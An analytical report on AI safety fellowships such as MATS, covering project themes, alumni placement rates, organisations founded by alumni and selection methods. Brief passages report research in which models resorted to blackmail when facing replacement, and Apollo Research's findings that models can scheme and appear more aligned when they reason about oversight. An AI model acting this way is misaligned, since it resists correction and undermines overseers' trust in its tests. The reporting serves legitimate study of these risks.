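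Governance fellowships may leave more of the choice of project to the fellow. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes each fellow as carrying out a research project "of their choice". GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) instead describes projects "under expert guidance", though a fellow can choose a project and also receive guidance.

### Which subjects fellowships cover

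These five projects mostly study the inner workings of language models. Garg's survey of four fellowships covers a wider range of subjects. He treats each project as a bet on what the next group of researchers should learn. That description fits advertised projects well, since some may change or fail before anyone writes a paper.

A count of themes also depends on how projects are labelled. In its spring 2026 list of 137 projects, SPAR gives one project three labels: alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. All three fit, because the project aims to detect signs of deception inside a model and stop harmful actions before they happen. But if every label is counted, this project counts three times, and the themes' shares add up to more than 100%. If each project could have only one label, someone would have to choose between interpretability and control for this one.

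Listings also vary in size. One MATS stream may include several fellows working full-time, while a SPAR project is part-time. Counting every listing equally therefore shows how often mentors advertise a subject, but is a poor measure of the hours spent on it. Weighting listings by the number of fellows, or by hours of funded research, would give a funder a better estimate of how much work each subject gets.

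Empirical work on language models probably accounts for most fellowship projects, and mechanistic interpretability is the first theme Garg highlights in his findings. Anthropic's list of research areas is entirely technical, with no separate category for policy or agent foundations. It includes interpretability, security, AI welfare and "model organisms", which are models or test situations that researchers set up to study a failure under controlled conditions. Fellows have also worked on jailbreaks and ways to oversee models more capable than their supervisors.

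*9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes Pivotal's fellowship as covering technical safety, governance and policy, technical governance, and the overlap between AI and biology. Most fellows finish a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. A policy report can be useful to a government and still get few academic citations, so comparing subjects by citations would favour technical work.

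Work aimed at restricting AI development is much rarer. In its ninth edition, AI Safety Camp opened applications for 29 projects, of which four (about 14%) were on restricting AI development by companies. It claimed to be the first programme with a special area for such work and hoped to expand it to 15 projects if it could raise the money. Many mentors in other programmes work for AI companies and are less likely to propose projects aimed at restricting their employers.

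Agent foundations is another small area, and funding may be part of the reason. *Why I funded PIBBSS* says that large AI safety funders had been moving away from both agent foundations and interpretability. Interpretability still has many mentors at AI companies, but agent foundations has fewer other sources of support. A subject can therefore be rare in fellowships even if many applicants want to study it.

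### Do the papers avoid the hard problems?

Pessimists about alignment research object that fellowship papers study problems that are tractable in current models and miss the ones that matter most. A future system might understand its situation better than its developers do, behave well whenever it suspects a test, and pursue goals that nobody can see in its ordinary behaviour. Researchers may learn very little about such a system by finding that a small model prefers cats.

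The structure of the programmes strengthens this objection. Fellows have four months to produce a paper, so sensible fellows and mentors will favour questions likely to yield a result in that time. A fellow who spends those months discovering that a theoretical problem was badly posed may learn more but have nothing to publish. Over many cohorts, this could train researchers to prefer questions that lead quickly to papers.

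Published papers can give outsiders a distorted view of the field. By its own account, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. Anyone who judges fellowships by their published papers has the same difficulty, because good work on poorly defined problems is hard to find and evaluate.

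Defenders reply that researchers can check their ideas on current models. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes a version of this case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models and now works on proxy tasks, which are testable tasks on today's models that stand in for important safety problems.

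The history of sparse autoencoders supports Nanda's view. In theory, a complete dictionary of a model's features was an attractive route to safety. Researchers learned how far the existing dictionaries were from complete only by building them for real models and comparing them with simpler methods. If they had only theorized, they might have believed in the plan for much longer.

Some of the problems that worry pessimists also appear in current models in a crude form. In one project, Anthropic fellows put 16 models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict between goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail. Pessimists can fairly object that the researchers built those situations to provoke such behaviour and that a more capable system might be less obvious about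 it, but the experiment at least provides a case for testing proposed remedies.

The defenders' argument is weaker for predictions about future models. Subliminal learning appeared in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama, and in Qwen it depended on the LoRA rank and the prompt. If a result does not carry over between similar models from the same period, nobody should be confident that it will hold for a much more capable one. Experiments on current models are better at showing that a proposed method fails than at showing that it will keep working.

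The objection is a good reason for funders to support some theoretical work and some projects that might not produce a paper. But it doesn't justify dismissing the experiments, because a safety method that fails on today's models is unlikely to work on harder cases.

### Three questions to ask about a fellowship paper

A reader can learn a good deal from one paper by asking whether the fellow chose the question, whether the result surprised the mentor, and whether others built on it.

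An author list rarely shows whether the fellow chose the research question. When fellows pick from ideas that mentors pitch, the choice is often only partly theirs. The acknowledgements and related-work section can show where an idea came from. In the sparse autoencoder paper, they trace it to Sharkey's earlier report. An interviewer could also ask the fellow which other projects they considered and why they turned them down. If the fellow only carried out the mentor's plan, the paper may still be excellent, but it is better evidence of the fellow's technical skill than of their research taste.

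One test of a fellow's paper is whether the result surprised the mentor. If the mentor already knew what would happen, the fellow mostly supplied labour and confirmation. Papers almost never report this, and people remember their own predictions badly once they know the answer. A programme could easily fix this by asking mentors to write down their predictions when the project starts. MATS could also compare each fellow's midway research plan with the finished paper. Surprise is not enough on its own, because surprising results are also more likely to be mistaken or to depend on unusual conditions.

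*Did others build on it?* A passing citation is weak evidence that they did, and so is a follow-up by the mentor's own team, which might have continued in that direction anyway. The evidence for subliminal learning is stronger because at least three other teams investigated the mechanism, and one of them found important limits. A critical follow-up still counts, since other researchers thought the claim was important enough to test. For the circuit-tracing tools, the equivalent would be a discovery that someone outside Anthropic made with them. It is usually too early to answer this question for a paper from the latest cohort, so a funder who must decide now has to rely on the first two.

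## Where the alumni went

For many fellows, a paper is a step towards a job. LASR Labs says it designed its programme to help people move into full-time AI safety roles, with a published result as evidence that they can do research. Programmes publish a placement rate to show that fellows get such jobs. This is the share of alumni who work in a stated kind of job at a stated time after the programme.

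### How to build a placement rate

A placement rate depends on who counts as an alumnus, which jobs count, when someone checks, and how many alumni they can trace, so the same careers can produce very different rates.

The safest denominator for a placement rate is everyone who started the programme, since leaving out dropouts would hide some failures. Deciding which jobs to count is harder. About five months after the spring 2024 extension, MATS followed up with its 36 fellows and heard from 18. Eleven worked full-time on AI safety, four did some safety-related work, and three had no job. The placement rate among these 18 is 61% if only full-time safety work counts and 83% if any safety-related work does.

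The share of alumni working on alignment depends heavily on whether independent research counts. In MATS's 2024 survey of its first four programmes, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Some independent researchers have a grant and a clear plan, while others are filling time between applications. A survey that puts both in one category can't show how many alumni are in each group.

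A programme also has to decide when to check on its alumni. Five months is early, and some of the three unemployed fellows may have found work since. But after several years, an alumnus's job may have little to do with the fellowship. A programme could check everyone at the same point, for example 18 months after they finish. It should also ask what alumni do now, because those who have "gone on to work" in AI safety include anyone who spent six months at a safety organisation and then went back to ordinary software work.

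### What missing answers can hide

Alumni who can't be traced may matter more than any of these definitions. Suppose a programme has 100 alumni, 46 of them answer a survey, and 80% of those who answer work in the field. That is about 37 people. If none of the other 54 work in the field, the true rate is 37%, and if all of them do, it is 91%. In general, if a share r of alumni answer and a share p of those work in the field, then

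rp ≤ true placement rate ≤ rp + (1 − r)

The width of this range is 1 − r, the share of alumni who did not answer. To narrow it to 10 percentage points, a programme would have to trace 90% of its alumni.

MATS had a 46% response rate in 2024, so the true figure behind its reported 78% could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. If only jobs and internships count, the range is 23% to 77%. The follow-up of the spring 2024 extension reached half of the fellows, so the true figure behind its 61% could be anywhere from 31% to 81%.

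Neither extreme is likely. Alumni with good news are probably more willing to answer, so the true rate is probably below the published one. If the alumni in the example who didn't reply worked in the field at half the rate of those who did, the overall rate would be 58%. A programme could narrow the range without spending much by looking up the people who didn't reply, or by trying hard to reach a random sample of them.

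### The published rates

| Programme | Rate | Whose careers | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 80% | Alumni who finished before 2025 | Working directly in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic | 40% | First cohort | Full-time job at Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Over 35% | "Past cohorts" | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Previous cohorts | Has "gone on to work" in AI safety or security |
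| Talos Network | 70% (58 of 83) | Alumni from 2022 to 2025 | Moved into a role contributing to AI policy and safety |

MATS has used the same 80% figure in several recruitment rounds. In the call for its ninth cohort, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni from before 2025 were "working on" AI safety or security. It changed the wording to "working directly in" for the summer 2026 cohort, and Dhan repeated the claim in June 2026. The group is fixed, but its members can change jobs, so a new count would probably have changed the figure a little. MATS may have reused an old one. In these notices, MATS doesn't give the number of people behind the 80% or the share of alumni it could trace.

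MATS's website gives a lower figure, 75%, for everyone who finished before 2026. If both figures use the same definition and the 80% still holds, fewer than 75% of the people who finished in 2025 work in the field. They have had less time to find a job, so this needn't mean the programme has become worse.

Anthropic measures only the share of fellows it hired itself. In December, Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025) reported the 40% figure for the first cohort. If Anthropic kept the cohort to its planned 10 to 15 people, 40% means four to six hires. One hire more or fewer would change the rate by 7 to 10 points, so the fall to "over 35%" is not evidence of a decline.

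With just over 200 fellows, 35% would mean about 70 hires, though the real number could be lower because "past cohorts" may leave out people still in the programme. Anthropic also says it has helped "many more" fellows into full-time safety work elsewhere, but gives no number. The 35% is therefore a minimum for placement in the field, if jobs at Anthropic count. The rate also depends on how many people Anthropic wants to hire, which has been growing fast and has little to do with the quality of the mentoring.

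LASR Labs reports the highest rate, 90%, and gives the least detail. It doesn't say how many alumni it has, how many it traced, or when it traced them. *LASR Labs applications open* (Riggs and Robertson, 2025) already gave the 90% figure in September 2025, and LASR Labs has kept it while adding cohorts. Its examples of alumni employers include Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, so its definition covers more than research. It also mentions alumni who do safety research in PhD programmes, but it is unclear whether the 90% includes them.

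Talos Network, which runs a fellowship in European AI policy, is the only one of the four to publish both numbers behind its rate, which lets readers check it. At the time of an earlier appeal, Talos had 66 graduates and was raising money for two more cohorts with a combined 35 to 40 fellows, which would bring the total to just over 100. *Support Talos*, the later appeal with the 58 of 83, describes an alumni network of over 100 people. The 83 may leave out the latest cohort or people Talos could not trace. With 101 alumni, the rate would be 57% if none of the missing 18 had found such a role and 75% if all of them had.

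Talos also matches its best fellows with six-month placements at think tanks and public institutions, and asks donors for €20,000 to fund each one. Some of the 58 may have been in these placements rather than in jobs their employers paid for. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, is on Talos's lists of both placement hosts and places where alumni now work.

### Clay's dataset of nine fellowships

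*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the largest count by an outsider. Christopher Clay compiled 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, which he estimated represent a third to a half of all alumni. About 80% of the people profiled worked in AI safety, most of them in the non-profit sector.

Clay calls the 80% figure preliminary and produced it quickly, extracting the data with AI tools and then judging by eye whether each person worked in AI safety. When a commenter on *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* asked how working in AI safety was defined, Clay replied that there was no formal definition. The profiles also include people who were still in a fellowship, and counting them as working in AI safety would raise the rate.

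Clay's count misses alumni who have no profile mentioning the fellowship. Clay found 218 people from MATS, and a commenter pointed out that MATS was claiming 446 alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship, though some senior safety researchers may also leave it off to avoid cold messages. If Clay saw half of all alumni, the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and if a third, from 27% to 93%. Clay's 80% matches MATS's own figure but does little to confirm it, since both probably miss many of the same people.

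The 80% probably describes careers in mid-2025, before the large cohorts of 2026. The text of the post has no date, but a copy was online by 12 February 2026, and Clay mentions building the dataset "this summer", most likely the summer of 2025. Clay's *AI Safety’s Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, on a closely related subject, came out that August.

The dataset is more reliable on people who did more than one fellowship, because identifying them doesn't require judging what counts as safety work.

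| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 21.2% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 25.8% | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
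| All | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

In total, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 did one afterwards, so 13 did both. MATS fellows were more likely to have come from another fellowship than to go on to one. The reverse was true of ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, which Clay suggests acts as a feeder for the others.

These percentages are probably too low. Recent alumni have had little time to do another fellowship, and Clay notes that people often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles. The counts also aren't fully consistent. Clay found nine direct links between GovAI and IAPS, two governance fellowships, but only four IAPS alumni are listed as having done any other fellowship. This may be because Clay filed some people under only one of their programmes.

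Clay thought it inefficient that over 10% of alumni did another fellowship. Commenters were less worried; one compared it to a student doing several internships, and another wondered how many people return mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant. Someone changing careers may well need six months of support, which two fellowships can provide.

Repeat fellows complicate placement rates. If a second fellowship counts as working in AI safety, 17 of ERA's 84 alumni could have counted as successes for ERA while they were still training elsewhere. When a repeat fellow does get a job, both programmes can claim it, just as they can with a shared paper.

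### The 2025 MATS survey

MATS's 2025 alumni survey had 123 respondents. The MATS selection analysis uses the 106 from the fourth cohort onwards, because it has no application data for earlier cohorts. Its outcomes table seems to be the most detailed public record of where MATS alumni work. A frontier lab here is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The last row gives the total across cohorts.

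| Latest cohort | Respondents | Received later funding | At an AI safety organisation | At a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 5.0 | 6 | 83% | 83% | 50% |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 45% | 100% | 91% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| 7.0 | 10 | 30% | 100% | 80% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| 8.0 | 15 | 20% | 100% | 87% |
| 8.1 | 18 | 22% | 94% | 100% |
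| All | 106 | 46% | 95% | 81% |

The last two columns count many of the same people. In the 8.1 group, 17 of the 18 respondents are at a safety organisation and all 18 are at a frontier lab. Across all cohorts, 101 of the 106 people are at a safety organisation and 86 are at a frontier lab, so at least 81 must be in both categories.

Some overlap would make sense, since a member of Anthropic's alignment team could tick both boxes. But that would mean about four in five respondents work at a handful of companies, which is very hard to believe. Clay found that most alumni who stayed in the field worked for non-profits. Most fellows in the spring 2024 extension had hoped to join a frontier lab, but in its follow-up MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to do so and succeeded. One fellow had joined a lab, in a technical role outside safety.

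The written summary below the table also conflicts with it, giving the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+" across cohorts. Missing answers can't explain the high rates, because the analysis counts blanks as "no", which would lower them. Most likely, a person or an AI agent miscoded the employer columns. The 81% and 95% figures aren't safe to quote until MATS publishes the survey question and the coding rule.

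Even with correct coding, we would learn little about placement from many of the respondents. The eighth cohort ran in summer 2025, so its 33 respondents answered during the programme or within weeks of its end. The 123 respondents are also only about 28% of the 446 alumni MATS claimed soon afterwards.

The funding column is more believable because the share of respondents with later funding falls from 90% in cohort 4.0 to about 20% in the eighth, as you would expect given that older cohorts have had more time to win grants.

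### Does a job at a frontier lab count?

MATS, Anthropic and LASR Labs all include alumni at frontier labs in their success stories. Many people who worry about AI think frontier labs are creating the danger, and some would count a job there as a failure. The disagreement is partly about what alumni do at the labs and partly about whether even safety work there helps.

The easier cases are alumni who work on *capabilities*, meaning they make models more powerful. In the 2024 MATS survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) chose this category. MATS later corrected its report to list three such alumni, two of whom had answered too late to be in the statistics. One worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model, and another described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Clay roughly estimates that 4.5% of the people in the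 dataset, around 30, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. It is unclear whether the 80% includes them. If it does, removing them would lower it to about 75%.

Critics of the labs have a strong argument against counting safety staff too. Safety research can make a product more useful, which brings in customers and money for the next, more powerful model. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models safer, but it also helped turn them into popular products. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, largely accepts the premise. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said that "all safety work is capabilities work" and that he was undecided about whether RLHF had sped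 up AI more than it should have. He also called the race between the companies very reckless. On the critics' view, a talented alumnus gives a lab skill and respectability but may have little power to slow it down.

The best argument on the other side assumes that companies will build very powerful AI anyway. Kidd thinks market forces make this close to inevitable, and that it is better if some of the builders know how to do it safely. A lab that sells a safer model of nearly the same quality also shows regulators that safety is practical, so other companies lose an excuse for neglecting it. And some research requires the newest models. For example, Kidd says researchers testing whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one need ever stronger models to see when supervision starts to fail.

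Kidd qualifies the last argument, saying that researchers outside the labs do excellent interpretability work on open models, which are now about as capable as the best models were a short time ago. An alumnus who joins a lab to do interpretability therefore needs another justification, such as influence over what the company releases.

The critics' argument is also limited, because if safety research speeds up AI wherever people do it, then a university group or non-profit that publishes a useful training method speeds it up too. That is a reason to look at the research as well as the employer. Lab employees are still a special case, because the company can move them to other work and use results it never publishes.

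It seems reasonable to count safety jobs at frontier labs as placements in the field but report them on a separate line, and to leave out capabilities jobs. Readers who object to the labs can then subtract that line. Doing so would probably change Talos's count little, because most of the employers it names are think tanks and public bodies, but it would remove every placement behind Anthropic's published rate. Programmes would have to ask alumni what they work on, since an employer's name doesn't show whether someone works on a safety team or in pretraining.

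## The organisations alumni founded

Some fellows start a new organisation instead of joining one. MATS puts the share at 10%, but has changed what it counts. In the call for its ninth cohort, MATS wrote that 10% of alumni who finished before 2025 had co-founded "active" AI safety or security start-ups. In January, MATS (2026) widened the category to "AI safety organizations or research teams" and gave a total of more than 30. By June, Dhan was counting active start-ups again, still at 10%.

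A research team can be part of an existing organisation, so the wider definition should give a higher figure. MATS may be rounding heavily or reusing an old count. The 10% is also a share of people, so a company started by two alumni counts twice. And because MATS counts only active start-ups, the figure can't show how often new organisations fail.

In January, MATS named eight of the 30 or more organisations founded by its alumni: Apollo Research, Atla AI, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem Labs, Workshop Labs and Watertight AI. Two more, PRISM Eval and the Center for AI Policy (an advocacy group), appear in testimonials in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. The table lists the organisations whose founders MATS identifies. A dash means MATS gives no size or funding.

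| Organisation | Founding fellow | Size and money | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn | 8 people at its launch in 2023; about $3.7 million in two Open Philanthropy grants; later a seed round | Active; became a for-profit company in 2026 |
| Timaeus | Jesse Hoogland | 4 people and $145,000 in October 2023; 8 people and about $2.5 million for 2025 | Its leaders are helping to form a larger organisation |
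| Leap Labs | Jessica Rumbelow | – | On MATS's list in January 2026; its former chief scientist now works at MATS |
| PRISM Eval | Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | – | Founder now building another company, WeaveMind |
| Center for AI Policy | Thomas Larsen | – | Founder now a researcher at the AI Futures Project |

An organisation can continue after its founder leaves, so the last two rows don't show that either one closed. But a funder should check both before counting them as active.

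### Apollo Research

Hobbhahn was a fellow in winter 2022–23, mentored by Evan Hubinger. By June 2023 he was running Apollo in London. According to MATS, he wrote in its 2024 alumni survey that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". In his testimonial for MATS, he says that founders need to know and trust each other, and that at MATS they could follow each other's research and find out whether they liked working together before committing to anything.

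This account plausibly describes something a salary alone would not provide, but some of the team's ties probably formed elsewhere. When Apollo Research launched, it wrote that many of its members had worked together before. Its starting team included Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, whose earlier work together had led to the sparse autoencoder paper.

Apollo Research mainly studies *scheming*, where an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo says in *About Apollo* that it tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024 and published the first evidence that frontier models can scheme when a task gives them a goal and an opportunity. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI on ways to train models not to scheme.

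Such training is hard to evaluate. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research reports finding that models can start to reason extensively about oversight during ordinary frontier training, and that they appear more aligned when they do. If training cut a model's rate of deception in tests from 10% to 1%, the lower rate alone couldn't show whether the model had become less inclined to deceive or better at noticing when someone was checking.

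Because of this problem, evaluations are now Apollo's second priority, behind research on whether and how scheming will arise in future models. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, in December 2025 the organisation judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. Two months later it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September 2026 Hobbhahn told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

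Apollo has clearly done work that AI companies wanted. It is harder to tell how often its tests changed a decision about training or release, which a funder would most like to know.

Apollo began as a non-profit, with the research organisation Rethink Priorities as its legal and financial host. In 2023 Apollo Research wrote that it would ideally be funded entirely by philanthropic or public money, and that it was wary of the incentives that selling audits or software would create. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. It argued that a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work.

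The new company raised money from investors and now sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents. As a safeguard, it reserved some board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. These changes are a reason to reassess any credit given to MATS in 2023 for helping to create a non-profit evaluator.

### Timaeus

Jesse Hoogland made a weaker claim for MATS in the same survey. He said that "something like this agenda would have probably come into existence" anyway, but probably more than a year later.

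Hoogland had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health-technology start-up, according to Timaeus. As a fellow in Hubinger's stream, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He then helped organise two conferences, which led to the research agenda. The mathematical expertise came largely from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who became research director.

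Timaeus studies how a model's internal structure forms during training, whereas most interpretability researchers study finished models. It uses *singular learning theory*, a branch of mathematics about models in which many different settings produce the same behaviour. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two adjustable numbers, a and b, behaves the same with a = 2 and b = 3 as with a = 1 and b = 6. Neural networks have a huge amount of this kind of redundancy.

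The theory measures redundancy near a good solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose error is at most ε above the minimum. For small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the *learning coefficient*. If the error rises in every direction, like the sides of a bowl, a model with two adjustable numbers has λ = 1, and halving ε halves the volume. If the solutions form a flat valley, so that the error rises in only one direction, λ = ½ and halving ε leaves about 71% of the volume. A lower λ means that more settings do the job about equally well, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

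Researchers can estimate λ repeatedly as a model trains. A sharp change suggests that the model has reorganised itself, so they know when to look for a new ability. They hope this will eventually let developers notice a dangerous trait as it forms, instead of relying only on tests of the finished model.

In a report on its first four months, Timaeus expected enough important structure to form in distinct stages for its approach to be viable, though it did not predict that all structure would. By the end of 2024, it reported that it had confirmed basic predictions of the theory and applied its techniques to models with billions of parameters. These are its own assessments, and measuring a large model's development is still some way from making the model safer.

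Hoogland and Murfet are now among the founders of a new organisation of researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team. They aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. If they succeed, MATS will deserve some credit, but a smaller share, because the institute's team brings its own leaders and experience, including running a £30 million research funding project.

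### Dividing the credit

MATS gave Hobbhahn a place to get to know possible co-founders. It gave Hoogland paid time and a mentor, Hubinger, who later advised Timaeus. The founders supplied the plans and years of work, and others supplied most of the money. Open Philanthropy gave Apollo $1,535,480 to start up and another $2,178,700 for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. It also gave Timaeus $1,557,000. Apollo's start-up grant alone was larger than Open Philanthropy's grant for the whole second MATS cohort.

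Suppose Apollo's work is worth 100 units, and that none of it would exist without any one of MATS, Hobbhahn and Open Philanthropy. Each of the three can truthfully claim to have made a difference of 100 units, but these claims add up to 300 units, three times what Apollo produced.

The claim of 100 is still useful to a funder deciding whether to support MATS, as long as everyone else's choices stay the same. One standard method for dividing credit is the *Shapley value*, which averages what each contributor adds on arrival across every possible order of arrival. Here nothing exists until all three have arrived, so the last to arrive adds all 100 units. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 33⅓ units.

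Open Philanthropy has funded both MATS and Apollo, so it risks counting Apollo's results twice by listing them under both sets of grants. It should count them once, against the combined cost of the grants.

One organisation can also appear several times in MATS's statistics. MATS lists Apollo as a start-up by an alumnus and as an employer of other alumni. Hobbhahn mentors MATS fellows, whose papers add to the publication count. The activity is real, but much of it follows from one event, the founding of Apollo.

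The credit should also match what the founder claims. If MATS brought Timaeus's agenda forward by a year, it deserves credit for that year, not for everything Timaeus produces. Even when a founder says that an organisation would not exist without MATS, some of its work might have been done anyway. Apollo's staff would have done something else with their time, and ARC Evals was already testing models for dangerous capabilities when Apollo launched. Both founders' statements are also guesses about what would have happened without MATS.

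### Why a few organisations could matter most

An organisation can hire people, raise money and keep producing research for years, so one successful founder could do more than dozens of alumni who each publish a paper or take a job that someone else could have done. The strongest case for MATS may therefore rest on two or three organisations.

This makes averages very unstable. If 39 of 40 organisations are worth 1 unit each and the other is worth 100, the average is about 3.5 units, but without the best organisation it is 1. A random sample of 10 would miss the best one three times out of four.

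It is just as hard to estimate how often a fellowship produces such a founder. If two of 300 alumni had founded an exceptional organisation, a 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 1,200 to one in 42. The two ends of that range differ by a factor of about 30 and could justify very different budgets. This uncertainty would also weaken any comparison with rejected applicants.

An influential organisation can also do a lot of harm, and averages based only on success stories leave this out. Describing the largest cases one by one, including the bad ones, is better than publishing an average value per founder.

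### Does AI safety need more founders?

Ryan Kidd, the MATS co-director, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives researchers more status, pay and access to advisers than people who build organisations. He thinks this drives potential founders away, and that AI risk tends to attract cautious, theoretical people, who are often not the kind to start companies. He admits that many of his claims lack support and that he has a conflict of interest as a founder himself.

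Kidd's case rests partly on growth rates. He writes that applications to mentor at MATS are growing by 50% a year, while the number of researchers in the field is growing by 25%. He wants the field to be 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At 25% a year, it would be only about six times larger, and a tenfold increase would require growth of about 33% a year. Kidd concludes that the field needs people who can create places for many others.

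He answers three objections. The first is that good ideas are too scarce. He names several research areas that could absorb more people, and says that new organisations could also look for ideas. The second is that growth would lower standards. He replies that grantmakers and selective programmes can keep their standards high. The third is that great founders may succeed without help. He points out that Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator, has still produced some very good companies.

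One commenter replied that the central examples of founders in AI safety are the people who started Anthropic and OpenAI, companies that many in the field think are making the danger worse. The commenter agreed that more people should start organisations, but thought the market would not steer them towards useful work and that, by default, a young founder might end up selling training environments to the big AI companies under a safety label. The commenter therefore wanted founders who had shown good strategic judgement, preferably by writing in public. Another commenter thought people could easily overestimate how much founders multiply their own efforts, since their recruits may drift towards easier but useless problems.

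Kidd knew of only two companies of the kind the critic feared, compared with about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. The critic answered that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two.

Kidd makes a good case that the field is short of organisations that can employ people, but this doesn't show that the next ones will do useful work. Apollo and Timaeus also fit the critic's advice quite well, since both founders did research under an experienced mentor before starting them, and Hobbhahn had published several pieces on interpretability.

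MATS's new founding track began on 28 September 2026. *Founding and Field-Building* invites founders and generalists, including people with no research background, to build and launch something during the fellowship. Their mentors are founders, investors and heads of organisations. One stream offers at least two half-hour meetings a week. Halcyon, which invests in new safety organisations, schedules 45 minutes every other week and gives people developing products full freedom to choose their direction. The success of Apollo and Timaeus is weak evidence for this track because their founders came through research.

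Some projects in the track will not be new organisations. Eleos, a non-profit concerned with the welfare of AI systems, wants fellows to run events and expand its existing work, and Halcyon wants some fellows to match people in its database with organisations it supports. MATS should report these projects separately from new organisations, and include abandoned projects in the total.

Investors who also mentor fellows will make credit for new companies harder to divide. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists Juniper Ventures, which invested in Apollo, as a mentor in the track for winter 2027. If Juniper later backs a company that one of its fellows starts, Juniper, MATS and the fellow could all count that company as their own success.

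## How much of alumni success is selection

Some fellows, like Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, already have a strong record when they arrive at MATS. If a programme mostly admits people like this, many of its alumni would have done well without it. An employer who could recognise them in advance could hire them directly and save the cost of a fellowship. MATS's selection data provides the best public evidence on how well anyone can recognise such people in advance.

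### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

For summer 2026, MATS reviewed all applications centrally for the first time. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Drew interest from a stream, such as a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
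| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on the waitlist. Elsewhere MATS says about 600 people reached the streams, but this figure seems to cover only the Empirical track, which had 638.

In the first screen, a language model removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It then graded the remaining applications against a set of rubrics. For the Empirical track, MATS combined the grades into one score:

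score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

R is research skill, T is technical skill and S is soft skills. Half of T is machine-learning engineering, 30% is software engineering and 20% is mathematics. MATS multiplies R by 1 if the applicant's research is directly relevant to the streams, by 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it is distant. A physicist with equal marks for R, T and S could therefore lose a fifth of the total score for having worked in a distant field. The multiplier favours people already close to alignment research, who are probably also the most likely to enter the field without help.

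The score eliminated about 60% of the applicants who passed the first screen. The streams then ranked fewer than a quarter of those who remained.

Mentors often disagreed with the score. In the table in MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, streams ranked 19% of the applicants in the lowest tenth, 30% in the third tenth and under 2% in the fourth. These figures don't support the document's recommendation to reject everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile of those who reach the streams, on the grounds that streams almost never rank them. A cut-off at the 40th percentile would have removed 33 of the 130 ranked applicants in the table, a quarter of the people mentors wanted.

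Neel Nanda runs his own selection process alongside the central one, and 23 of his trainees were in the summer 2026 pool. According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 14 of them failed the score cut. Streams still ranked eight of those 14, almost the same rate as for the trainees who passed (five of nine). Nanda's own process probably accounts for many of these rankings. He may have learned things about his trainees that an application can't show, or he may prefer people he has trained.

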